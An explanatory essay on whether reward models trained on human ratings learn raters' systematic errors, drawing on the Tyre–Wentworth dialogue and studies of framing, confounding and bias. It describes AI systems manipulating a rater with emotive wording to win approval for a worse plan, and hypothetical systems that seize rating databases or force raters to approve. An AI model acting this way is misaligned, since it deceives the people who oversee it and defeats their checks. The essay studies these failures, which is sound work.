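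Other regular errors have nothing to do with wording. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about item 20 between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Wentworth describes a day at a theme park. He spends 95% of the day waiting in queues, but they make up only about 30% of what he remembers. A visitor asked that evening would probably rate the day more highly than her experience at the time justified, and a model could learn to predict this.

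### Collecting every rating in the same frame

Developers can remove the incentive to learn about wording by holding the wording constant. If Hugh sees only plain proposals, his ratings don't vary between frames, and the formula gives a gain of zero. A frame-blind model that predicts 0.70 for plan A and 0.55 for plan B is then as accurate as a frame-aware one. So an accurate predictor doesn't have to include the effect of wording, even though Hugh is as easy to sway as before.

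Showing each plan half the time in each wording instead raises a predictor's gain from knowing the wording from 0.0074 to 0.0116, because an even split makes the ratings of each plan vary more. Randomising in this way does, however, prevent one plan from getting more than its share of emotive wording.

Keeping the frame constant is practical for short, structured proposals. It is much harder for a chatbot's answers, where the wording is often part of what the user asked for. A developer could rewrite every answer in a standard style before people rated it, but rewriting a condolence letter in the style of a technical manual would change what they were rating. Raters' mood and fatigue would also still vary from day to day.

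Errors that don't vary with the frame would remain, as with Goldin and Reck's method. For example, if the standard description of plan B never mentions the neighbouring village, the model will learn Hugh's uninformed ratings without needing to represent what he doesn't know.

### Whether the intended concept is simpler

A learner favors some hypotheses over others. If "good flood protection" is a simpler idea than "what Hugh would approve of after reading this proposal", a model might learn the simpler one even if its predictions are slightly worse.

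Wentworth gave a reason for hope in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A system can't track every detail of the world, so to predict distant events it needs summaries of the information that matters far away. He calls these summaries natural abstractions, and expects many kinds of neural network to use them. To predict a traffic jam, for instance, a system needs the positions of the cars but not of every atom in them. If some human values are natural abstractions, a model may have learned them before it receives any ratings.

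In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth still expects training to favour the rating process. He thinks a system would probably have a concept such as human happiness, but he treats whether it pursues that concept as a separate question. Wherever high ratings and happiness diverge in training, the system earns more reward by pursuing high ratings.

Tyre replies that the order of learning could matter. Early in training, the system would not yet have a detailed model of how people produce ratings, so simpler lessons like "don't hurt people" might shape its motives first. But he sees a difficulty with this suggestion. The system has to generalise enough to treat stabbing someone with a birch-handled knife as just as bad as stabbing them with a pine-handled one, but not so far that it explains every example as the output of a rating process and follows that process instead.

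The calculation about bits shows why Tyre's suggestion depends on the amount of data. After 50 ratings, knowing the wording of Hugh's proposals would save fewer than 7 bits, but describing its effect would take 15, so a learner that favoured simplicity would leave the wording out. The saving grows with every rating, though, while the description stays the same length. A preference for simplicity can therefore protect the intended concept for a while, but not indefinitely if training continues to reward small improvements in accuracy.

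The intended concept may not be the simpler one anyway. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals for steering training towards the direct translator, including one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the AI system. A human simulator could pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person might believe in after watching the video, then answering as if that situation were real. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the AI's knowledge, this trick would be too.

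### Changing what the model has to predict

If developers trained a model on Hugh's considered ratings, knowing the wording would add nothing, but these ratings are expensive to collect.

An easier approach is to keep the reported ratings but interpret them differently. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what an evaluator believes about an AI system's behaviour and using that model to infer her values from her feedback. Suppose Hugh approves of plan B because he thinks the water will flow into an empty reservoir. His rating is then evidence that he likes the idea of filling the reservoir, but little evidence of whether he would accept flooding the village.

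*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a person's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. A simple version would multiply the difference between two scores by a reliability number. Say that raters with little expertise choose plan A 55% of the time. The ordinary formula would put A ahead by 0.2. If the developer estimates that these raters have a reliability of 0.2, the adjusted formula puts A ahead by 1.0, because

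1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 1.0)) ≈ 0.55.

This kind of adjustment allows for raters who can barely tell the plans apart. It can't account for raters who regularly prefer the worse plan, because the better plan gets more than half of the choices whenever reliability is positive. To explain Hugh's preference for B when both plans have emotive wording, the formula needs an extra term that shifts his choices towards B.

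Correcting for errors in this way means modelling them. If the developer wants to discount the effect of emotive wording, some part of the system has to estimate it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies here, so the data alone can't determine the correction.

Demski suggests asking people to classify made-up examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels bridges. Such a bridge is still a bridge, but nobody there has labelled it as one, so people's answers would separate the two hypotheses. He isn't sure exactly how this should work, and it requires the AI system to explain its concepts in terms that people understand, which is itself a hard problem. For an approval model, the developer could ask Hugh to judge a flood plan in a town where nobody rates plans. But Hugh would still be reading a description of that town, and its wording could influence him.

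### Replies to item 20

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects eight team members' own views on Yudkowsky's list, including two comments on item 20. One person mostly agreed with the item but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit systematic errors in the oversight. Another agreed with the literal claim but was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

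Neither comment denies that raters make regular errors. The hope for smarter oversight partly challenges the assumption that the model can find them. Raters assisted by a stronger AI system might still make systematic errors, but these could be too subtle for a weaker model to learn. The raters would have to keep this advantage as the model improved. The post summarises item 20 using only the sentence about systematic errors. Some of the team responded to the summaries and others to the original text, so their agreement may not extend to Yudkowsky's conclusion about the best predictor.

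Tyre questions why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be so harmful. Wentworth answers that the word "bias" misleadingly suggests ratings that are roughly right everywhere. In his view, the ratings are spectacularly wrong in some situations, and a model would be acceptable only if it were approximately right in every situation. Tyre's question is about harm, which depends on how a system uses the predictions. It doesn't challenge the claim that an accurate predictor would reproduce the errors.

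Wentworth also points out that item 20 leaves open whether training would produce an AI system that pursues ratings at all. He guesses that the AI researcher Alex Turner would hope that, with luck, the system learns the intended concept of happiness and pursues it instead of the labels. That outcome is compatible with item 20, because a system could fully understand what makes Hugh give high ratings and still pursue something else.

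### Representing the wording or absorbing its effect

A model can reflect the influence of wording without representing wording. The frame-blind model gives plan B 0.79, which is 0.24 more than Hugh's average rating of it in plain wording. For plan A, the difference is only 0.01. The model's scores include the effect of emotive language, but someone who saw only those scores couldn't tell how much of each one came from the wording.

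Most reward models for chatbots are between frame-blind and frame-aware, because they read the whole text of an answer. Such a model could match Hugh's averages by giving plan B 0.55 in plain wording and 0.85 in emotive wording, but each score would be a single number that doesn't separate the plan from its presentation. A developer could find the effect of the wording by scoring the same plan in both wordings. A separate input for the frame would make this comparison easier, because the developer could change the frame without changing the description of the plan.

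In an example with two plans and two wordings, a table of four numbers predicts Hugh's average ratings perfectly without any psychological theory of him. With 100 plans and 20 wordings, the table would need 2,000 numbers, and it would have no entry for a new wording. A general account of what moves Hugh, such as fear for his neighbours or a liking for confident experts, could predict his response to appeals he has never seen. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the best predictor uses a psychological concept is therefore most plausible for a model that has to handle varied and unfamiliar proposals.

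Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal how a model works. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted labelers' choices about as well as other labelers did. They might have represented what sways labelers, or they might just have reacted to answers much as labelers do, the way one labeler can predict another's choice by consulting her own opinion. A researcher could look for the difference by describing the rater to the model. If the model predicts that confident language will impress an exhausted rater more easily than a rested one, and real ratings bear this out, it has learned something about raters as well as answers.

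## Does modelling these factors make predictions more reliable?

A frame-aware model predicts Hugh's past ratings better than a frame-blind one, but a developer usually wants more than that. The model also has to predict his ratings of proposals that an AI system has just written, in wordings he has never seen. The developer may also hope that a high score means Hugh would still approve after thinking it over, but a model that does well on one of these tasks can do badly on another.

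### Three tests of an approval model

A frame-blind model predicts 0.71 for plan A and 0.79 for plan B. A developer can use a frame-aware model to predict Hugh's rating either for the wording he will actually read or always for plain wording. The table gives the mean squared error of each approach, excluding the spread of ratings within each wording. The last column assumes the same mix of wordings as in the past data.

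| Model | Reported ratings, past mix of wordings | Reported ratings, all plain | Reported ratings, all emotive | Considered approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-blind | 0.0074 | 0.0289 | 0.0026 | 0.0761 |
| Frame-aware, asked about the actual wording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0835 |
| Frame-aware, always asked about plain wording | 0.0363 | 0 | 0.0463 | 0.0115 |

When the developer asks about the actual wording, the frame-aware model predicts Hugh's reported ratings perfectly but is the least accurate at predicting his considered approval. Its error on considered approval is 0.0074 higher than the frame-blind model's, exactly the amount by which its error on reported ratings is lower. The two amounts would match with any figures, provided Hugh's considered rating of a plan doesn't depend on the wording, because the model's predictions include the changes that wording causes in his reported ratings,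 and these add to its error.

When the developer asks the same model about plain wording, its answers are poor predictions of what Hugh will say but by far the best guide to what he would think after a day. They improve as a guide because the developer uses the model differently and because Hugh's plain-wording ratings happen to be close to his considered ones.

The zeros in the table also depend on the training data containing both wordings. Suppose an AI system writes a version of plan B that is far more emotive than anything Hugh has read. A model that has learned that emotive language raises ratings might predict 0.95. If Hugh finds the proposal embarrassing and gives it 0.50, that model is wrong by 0.45, while the frame-blind model, still predicting 0.79, is wrong by 0.29. These figures are invented, but they show how an extra input can make predictions worse when a pattern learned from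 past ratings no longer holds.

Searching for a high score makes the problem worse. Suppose the system drafts 20 versions of a plan that Hugh would rate equally, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest predicted rating will, on average, be about 0.09 too high. The system picks that version because of its error, which would have been harmless in a randomly chosen proposal.

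### Why leaving out the wording doesn't remove its effect

The frame-blind model ranks B higher only because B's past proposals were usually worded emotively. This is an example of confounding, because the wording affects the ratings and also tends to go with a particular plan. The model's estimate for the plan therefore includes the effect of the wording.

The frame-blind prediction for plan x averages over wordings f according to how often that plan had each one:

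E[y | x] = Σ P(f | x) E[y | x, f].

To remove the confounding, the developer can use the same weights for every plan:

adjusted rating of x = Σ P(f) E[y | x, f].

Half of all past proposals had emotive wording, so the adjusted ratings are 0.725 for A and 0.70 for B, which puts A ahead. A frame-blind model would learn the same ratings if the developer had chosen each proposal's wording by coin toss.

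Adjusting old data takes less work than collecting new ratings, but it requires a record of the wording and some examples of each plan in each wording. It also fails if something unrecorded varies with the wording. If Hugh tended to read emotive proposals late in the day, when he was tired, the adjustment would count the effect of tiredness as an effect of wording. Choosing the wording by coin toss avoids this, because the toss is unrelated to the time of day.

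Randomising means the developer needs many more ratings, because A's lead is only 0.025 and individual ratings vary a lot. With a standard deviation of 0.2 within each wording, as before, the developer would need about 660 ratings of each plan for the expected lead to be twice its standard error. If Hugh read only plain proposals, the lead would be 0.15, and about 15 ratings of each plan would be enough.

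The developer also chooses the 50–50 split. If emotive wording were randomly assigned 60% of the time instead, the plans would tie, and above 60% B would win. Recording the result of each coin toss lets the developer reweight the two wordings later.

Training the model to score a plan the same in both wordings would not stop it from ranking the wrong plan first. The developer could do this by rewriting every old proposal in the other wording and giving the copy Hugh's original rating. The model would then learn to ignore wording, but it would predict 0.71 for A and 0.79 for B in either version.

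### Habits that reward models pick up

Commercial and academic reward models are trained on much messier data than Hugh's. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for unintended tendencies in ten open-source reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. The vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 words, word fragments and pieces of code.

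The models' scores differed more than their similar training would suggest. Two models came from the same developer, but one gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and the other to "freedom" and "opportunity". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in one case. The researchers suspect that such words appeared mostly in rejected answers in the training data. If so, this is another case of confounding, because the models penalised the words for the answers they appeared in.

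Reward models also tended to give more common words higher scores. All ten models did this when the question asked for the best thing ever, and seven did when it asked for the worst. Positive words are common in English, which could explain part of the pattern, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The link then remained in only two models for the best thing, but in eight for the worst. The researchers suggest that it comes from the language models on which developers built the reward models. If so, a correction based on the psychology of raters would not address it.

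Christian and colleagues also report a framing effect. When the question was positive, most models distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only half the models showed this reversal. They compare this with a finding about people choosing between a dream holiday with serious drawbacks and an unremarkable local trip. People tend to pick the dream holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel.

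The comparison with people is suggestive, but positive words are better answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so developers would want some of this sensitivity. The researchers' practical worry is more convincing. Companies usually ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse, so reward models may learn to tell good answers from excellent ones but not bad answers from dangerous ones.

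One-word answers are also unlike the conversations that developers train reward models on. This difference limits what the study shows about ordinary use, but it makes the results relevant to the second test, in which a system searches for high-scoring text that nobody has rated.

Length and confidence cause the same problem. If raters like long answers partly because they look thorough, a reward model may learn to favour padding. The chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version that estimates which answer its AI judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This is a causal correction similar to the adjustment for emotive wording.

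But unlike a coin toss, an answer's length depends on its content. If an answer about plan B is longer because it warns about the neighbouring village, a statistical correction could count some of the warning's value as an effect of length. To correct for confidence, a developer could have raters judge a hesitant and an assertive version of the same claim, then subtract the difference. That would help if the claim is false or uncertain. But if the evidence is strong, the assertive wording is accurate, and removing its whole advantage would favour needless hedging.

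### Learning a person's biases from data

A developer could model how a person turns goals into decisions, instead of correcting for one feature at a time. Researchers tested this idea before chatbots were common, mostly by having a program infer someone's goals from their actions.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used simulated people whose goals they knew. Each one moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. The researchers inferred each simulated person's goals, then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

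A model that assumed everyone planned perfectly recovered 67% of the reward on average, and one that assumed people were unbiased but made random mistakes recovered 80%. A neural network that learned the biases recovered 90% when the researchers first showed it tasks with known goals. Without known goals, it recovered 86% if it started out imitating a perfect planner.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward and the network only about 87%. Their full results support learning biases more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact method did very badly when its assumption about the person was wrong. When the simulated person had no systematic bias but acted with some randomness, the exact method recovered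 9% and the network 91%.

The researchers also tested how well each method predicted a person's moves after they had rearranged the walls of the grid. These are the results for the perfect planner:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Available reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Learn biases and goals together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn both, starting from perfect planning | 63.6% | 88.5% |
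| Assume perfect planning and calculate exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost none of the reward, while the worst predictor recovered nearly all of it. The exact method's low accuracy is partly misleading, because several moves are often equally good and it could easily predict one the person didn't choose. That doesn't explain the result in the first row. Without a starting assumption about how people plan, the network could divide their behaviour between goals and biases arbitrarily, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

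These simulations used simple tasks and networks that are now old. But the result doesn't depend on the networks predicting poorly, so a modern system that predicts people much better could still misjudge what they want.

Biases can also make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing a path near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she values more, so her path reveals little about her preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn more from her path.

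### When the model of bias is slightly wrong

No model of a person's biases will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small mistake can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The model's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between what the person would do and what the model predicts, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. However small a divergence the developer allows, some possible person stays within that limit but has goals the method would get badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a dataset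 so closely.

The encouraging theorem rules out such cases. It assumes, roughly, that people respond smoothly and consistently to what they want. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because she starts to like chocolate even more. If θ* stands for the person's true goals, θ̃ for the inferred ones and c for the strength of this assumption, then

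expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the error in the model of the person halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred goals. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption fails even in some simple navigation tasks.

They also tested the idea on a video game in which players land a spacecraft. They collected attempts from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As they shifted the assumed model of the players from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the method's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. The test was small, and the method had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. It supports the modest claim that a better model of people's mistakes can help if the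 developer starts with the right kind of model.

In Hugh's case, suppose the developer assumes that emotive wording adds the same amount to every plan's rating, when it actually adds 0.05 to A and 0.30 to B. Fitting a model with this assumption to the past ratings gives a bonus of 0.175 and estimates for plain wording of 0.675 for A and 0.65 for B, compared with true figures of 0.70 and 0.55. The model ranks the plans correctly but greatly understates A's lead. If the developer had instead borrowed a bonus of 0.10 from another study, the correction would have been too small, and B would have stayed ahead by 0.71 to 0.69.

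### Building psychology into training

Some training methods for language models borrow from the psychology of choice. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that losses matter more to them than equal gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, a typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

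Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) applies this idea to answers that people have marked as good or bad. It measures how much more likely the model is to give an answer than its starting version was, and compares this with an average used as the reference point. Training then raises the perceived value of the good answers and lowers the probability of the bad ones. The effect levels off for extreme cases, so the method largely ignores examples that strongly contradict what the model has learned. This helps if those examples were rated carelessly, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the method can also ignore difficult examples that the model needs.

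KTO outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model, on a test of school mathematics. When trained on the same data with each method, a model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO.

KTO gives good and bad examples equal weight by default, so its results don't show that modelling loss aversion makes training more reliable. When the researchers doubled the relative weight of bad examples, which is close to the ratio measured in people, the mathematics score fell to 47.0% and the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%, though a coding score rose slightly. For data with unequal numbers of good and bad examples, they generally recommend weights that give the good examples equal or somewhat greater total influence. They suggest that giving bad examples more influence may work better for preventing toxic answers.

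The weights have therefore become more like practical settings than a description of human psychology. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another training method, describes them as a way to handle data with far more bad examples than good. The mathematics, reasoning and coding tests measure whether answers are correct, so they provide little evidence of how well KTO captures people's approval.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used psychology more directly in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They turned transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into games in which a prosecutor presents evidence to a simulated court. They told a language model to play the court and update its belief in the defendant's guilt using a particular formula.

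One formula comes from the economist David Grether. It changes Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, by adding two exponents:

odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of evidence)^β × (odds before)^α.

If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 4, and a witness's statement is eight times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian would reach odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of guilt. Someone with β = 0.5, who underreacts to evidence, would reach only 41%.

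Large language models followed such formulas fairly well from instructions alone, while small ones struggled. Training three small models on the formulas reduced their error by 26.5% on average, even with more extreme settings than they had seen in training. These results measure how well the models follow an equation and don't show that people follow it too.

To compare predictions with real decisions, Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's formula to the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. The stronger language models matched the historical verdicts about 5% to 9% better with these settings than with a description of a character to play. The comparison favoured the formula because its settings came from verdicts in the same session. The researchers treat the settings as describing the judge, but juries normally gave the verdicts at the Old Bailey, so the settings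 may describe a changing group of people rather than one person's way of thinking.

The language models also had their own biases. The order of the evidence affected their verdicts even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule, under which order makes no difference. A developer who uses a language model as a stand-in for Hugh may therefore mistake the model's framing effects for Hugh's.

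### Changing the raters to fit the model

A developer can also make predictions more accurate by changing how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this produces better training data. People compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers knew what participants were trying to achieve because they had taught everyone these rules.

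Someone comparing two routes could add up the points collected on each, or judge how far each fell short of the best possible decisions. These approaches can favour different routes. A vehicle that makes poor choices near some coins may collect more points in a short clip than one heading efficiently towards its destination. Training methods have to rely on an assumption about which approach raters use, and they can learn the wrong goals if it is false.

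In the first experiment, the researchers displayed either the points or the shortfall beside each route, without telling people to use the number. People's choices shifted towards the number they saw and usually produced better reward functions. But a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the goal, so the experiment mainly shows how easily a display can influence answers.

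The next experiment used training, which a company could provide in practice. Of three groups of ten people, one learned to judge routes by points, one learned to judge them by shortfall, and one received neither lesson. Both lessons made people's choices more predictable under the intended model. The shortfall lesson also led to better reward functions, but the points lesson led to comparatively poor ones, so more predictable choices didn't guarantee that a system could learn the right goal from them.

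Training people in one game and then collecting their judgements in another worked only for the points method. The researchers suspect that learning the harder shortfall method and then a new game tired people out, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. In the final experiments, the researchers changed only the question, and this had significant effects for some combinations of question and setting but not others.

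The question is a frame, so this work deliberately uses framing effects to improve the data. That is reasonable when the goal is fixed and the researchers know it. With Hugh, nobody has a correct answer to check his ratings against. A developer could make them almost perfectly predictable by training him to approve whichever flood plan is cheaper, but would learn nothing about what he thought of the plans before the training. It would be better to train him to look for consequences the proposal doesn't mention, then check whether his immediate ratings move closer to those he gives after a day.

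Raters may also change their answers without any training. Earlier studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues review found that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape an AI system, because they want to teach it the right behaviour.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

An approval model can affect the approval it predicts. Once an AI system uses the model to choose plans and wording, Hugh reads different proposals from those in the training data, and his ratings change. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. The model needs to be accurate on the ratings Hugh gives after the system starts using it, and past data can't measure that accuracy directly.

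Developers often respond by collecting new ratings and retraining, as Christiano and colleagues did with their game-playing agents. Suppose an AI system learns to write every proposal emotively. Hugh now rates proposal A 0.75 and proposal B 0.85. After retraining, even a model that ignores framing predicts both ratings exactly, and further retraining doesn't change it. Researchers call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model of the ratings that its own use produces.

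If the system had written every proposal plainly, retraining would have produced a model that predicts 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B. That model would be just as stable and accurate. The developer therefore can't use accuracy to tell which of the two situations is better, even though a different plan has the higher predicted rating in each. Hugh's considered ratings are 0.72 for A and 0.40 for B in both.

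The example assumes that Hugh reacts to emotive wording the same way every time. After months of alarming proposals, he might become suspicious and give the emotive version of B only 0.65. A frame-aware model that had been exactly right would now be wrong by 0.20. If the system then switched to another appeal, Hugh might eventually tire of that too, and the model would never stay accurate for long. His ratings could also rise, because people tend to grow fonder of things they have chosen.

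Acting on predictions also limits what the system can learn. If it always proposes B, Hugh stops rating A, so no new ratings can correct the model if it has underestimated A. A developer can keep checking by choosing both the plan and its wording at random in a small, randomly selected share of cases. Ratings from those cases would show whether the effect of emotive wording has changed and whether A should be reconsidered. Everything else Hugh has read from the system could still affect these ratings, so the cleanest comparison would come from similar people who have never used it.

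## Does acting on the predictions lead to manipulation?

An approval model can't harm Hugh if it only forecasts his ratings, but it becomes dangerous when an AI system uses the forecasts to decide what to propose and how to word it. The proposal with the highest predicted rating may then be the one that most exploits his weaknesses.

### The exploitation argument

Suppose a system has a frame-aware model that predicts Hugh's average ratings perfectly, and can choose both the plan x and the wording f. It picks the pair with the highest expected rating:

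(x*, f*) = argmax over x and f of E[y | x, f].

The four possible proposals have predicted scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.85, so the system proposes the highest-scoring one, plan B in emotive wording. Hugh gives it 0.85, as predicted, but after a day's reflection he would give it 0.40. The system found this proposal because the model correctly predicted how strongly emotive wording affects him, so on this argument, better prediction makes exploitation more effective.

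The result changes if the system has a different model or less control:

| Model | Who chooses the wording | Plan proposed | Hugh's rating on reading it | Hugh's rating after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-aware | The system | B | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Frame-aware | Always plain | A | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Frame-blind | A coin toss | B | 0.70 on average | 0.40 |
| Frame-blind | Always plain | B | 0.55 | 0.40 |

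A frame-blind model also leads to plan B, but Hugh then has a better chance of stopping it. If he rejects anything he rates below 0.60, he will reject B when it is worded plainly and accept it when it is worded emotively. A model that accounts for wording therefore lets the system get past Hugh's only check. Such a model does no damage if the wording is always plain, so the argument also depends on the system being free to choose the wording.

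*Why we want unbiased learning processes* makes a more general version of this argument, about agents that learn their goals as they go. It calls the learning process biased if the agent can manipulate it through its choice of policy. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions, and the one it takes determines its reward function. An agent with less direct control can also manipulate the process if a person's "yes" or "no" determines the reward and the agent can trick or coerce the person into giving a particular answer. If Hugh's approval sets the goal, emotive wording is one way to get a "yes".

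Searching for high ratings can do less harm than it does with Hugh's two plans. Suppose there are 100 plans, and Hugh's considered ratings of them follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The wording shifts each rating up or down by an unrelated amount, also with a standard deviation of 0.08. The plan with the highest reported rating will get about 0.78 from Hugh at first and 0.64 after reflection. If the standard deviation of the wording's effect doubles to 0.16, these figures become 0.95 and 0.59. Hugh is then more overoptimistic about the winning plan, but it is still better than an average one. Choosing by considered ratings would have found a plan rated about 0.70.

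In the running example, the search backfires because the worse plan gains more from emotive wording. That could easily happen in practice, since a plan with a serious drawback has more to gain from wording that distracts from the drawback.

### How wrong can the ratings be?

Small, predictable errors in human ratings may be tolerable. Wentworth's condition in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* allows them, because it requires a reward model to be only approximately right everywhere. He connects this condition to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. He thinks the law is about how a measure generalises, not how closely it approximates what people want.

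Errors in a model's scores are tolerable if they are small for every option. Suppose each score is within C of the considered rating. At worst, the model overrates its top-scoring option by C and underrates the best option by C, so the top-scoring option is at most 2C worse than the best. If C = 0.02, the loss is never more than 0.04, however many options the system searches.

For Hugh's plans, the frame-aware model's predictions differ from his considered ratings by as much as 0.45, so the guarantee limits his loss only to 0.90, nearly the whole scale. He actually loses 0.32, the difference between his considered ratings of A and B. If the system uses only plain wording, the largest prediction error is 0.15 and the guarantee limits his loss to 0.30, but he actually loses nothing.

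Tyre doubts that Goodhart's law is only about generalisation. At 20, he set himself a daily page target and ended up reading easier books. Easy books are too ordinary for this to be a failure to generalise to unusual cases. He still accepts that the worst problems come when a model is wildly wrong in situations where it has little data.

His example is stronger than that concession suggests. In Hugh's case, 40% of past proposals were for plan B in emotive wording, so the error that harms him most involves a kind of proposal that was already common. The calculation with C depends on the largest error among the options the system can choose, whether or not those options are new. Wentworth adds that larger errors can be harmless for options that both the model and the person rate very low, presumably because a system would be unlikely to choose them.

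Tyre also wonders whether giving an AI enough examples, perhaps a trillion happy and unhappy situations, would solve the problem. Its concept of happiness wouldn't match his exactly, but it might be accurate in every respect that matters to him. He wouldn't mind if the AI filled the world with happy people emulated on computers, but he would be horrified if it created beings that behaved happily and experienced nothing.

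Wentworth replies that a vague request doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. If Alice asks for a "flurgle" and isn't sure whether she means a chair, a petunia or a volcano, Bob can't satisfy her just by handing her a petunia. He also grants that an AI that truly pursued the learned concept might turn out all right, but he worries mainly that training on ratings would give it a different aim. Tyre objects to the comparison with Alice because a trillion examples contain far more information than one undefined word.

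But more examples help only if people judge them well. One reader of the dialogue suggests asking how much society should be willing to spend to save a child from leukaemia. The reader expects most people to say there is no limit, which can't be right, since the money could also save other children. A million such answers would still mislead the AI, even if they all agreed.

Other readers dispute how much damage intense optimisation would do. One of them, who proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, treats a rating as the true value plus an error. If very large true values are more common than very large errors, selecting more strongly for high ratings keeps finding better outcomes. In some cases this holds even when large errors are more common, provided the errors are unrelated to the true values and extreme cases of both are rare enough. Another reader objects that a bad measure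 may not contain the true value at all, since it might match what people want in familiar cases and have almost nothing to do with it elsewhere. The first reader accepts that assuming unrelated errors is probably the weakest part of the work.

### Would a trained system aim at the ratings?

A system that consults an approval model before each action, as Arthur does, aims at predicted ratings by design. It is less clear what a system only trained with ratings would aim at, but Wentworth expects it to pursue the ratings themselves.

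He imagines what could happen after training, when such a system has more power. If it aims at whatever a person would approve of in a few snapshots of the world, it could arrange those scenes and do anything at all in the rest of the world. If it aims at the judgements of particular raters, it could lock them into mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button. If it aims at the record of their judgements, it could take over the database and fill it with approvals.

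Tyre points out that raters would punish this behaviour if they saw it in a simulation. Wentworth answers that the system might learn to avoid trapping simulated people only because the real raters would give it a low score. The same reasoning would lead it to trap the real raters once it could. This requires only an accurate model of where its ratings come from, not a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

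Tyre isn't fully convinced. Training would reward some behaviour that really is good along with behaviour that only looks good, and he thinks the good behaviour might keep the system from taking over the world to control a few cameras. Wentworth replies that a general intelligence mostly acts by modelling the world and searching for plans that serve some internal goal, with relatively little influence from fixed habits. Tyre points to GPT-4, which seemed fairly general to him but might work more like a collection of overlapping habits.

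Tyre also takes some encouragement from evolution. It made people care about status, though not much about spreading their genes, and they still pursue status in careers that didn't exist when the motive evolved. This suggests that a crude training process can produce a goal that survives in new circumstances. Tyre admits that he may be treating status as the target only because people ended up caring about it.

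Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, questions whether training makes systems care about reward. He accepts that nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligent agent human values, but argues that we also don't know how to make an agent care about its reward data. One reader of the dialogue finds Turner's arguments persuasive for systems trained like ChatGPT, first to imitate text and then on ratings of individual actions, but not for AI that works more like a brain or that finds and uses a lot of new information.

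Perfect raters would remove the reward for misleading people, but they wouldn't determine what a system learns to want. If outcomes with happy people always received high ratings in training, the system could learn to want either the happiness or the ratings. Wentworth says other influences, such as which goal is simpler, would determine which. Tyre asks whether ratings would be safe if people could understand everything the AI knew, and Wentworth answers "maybe".

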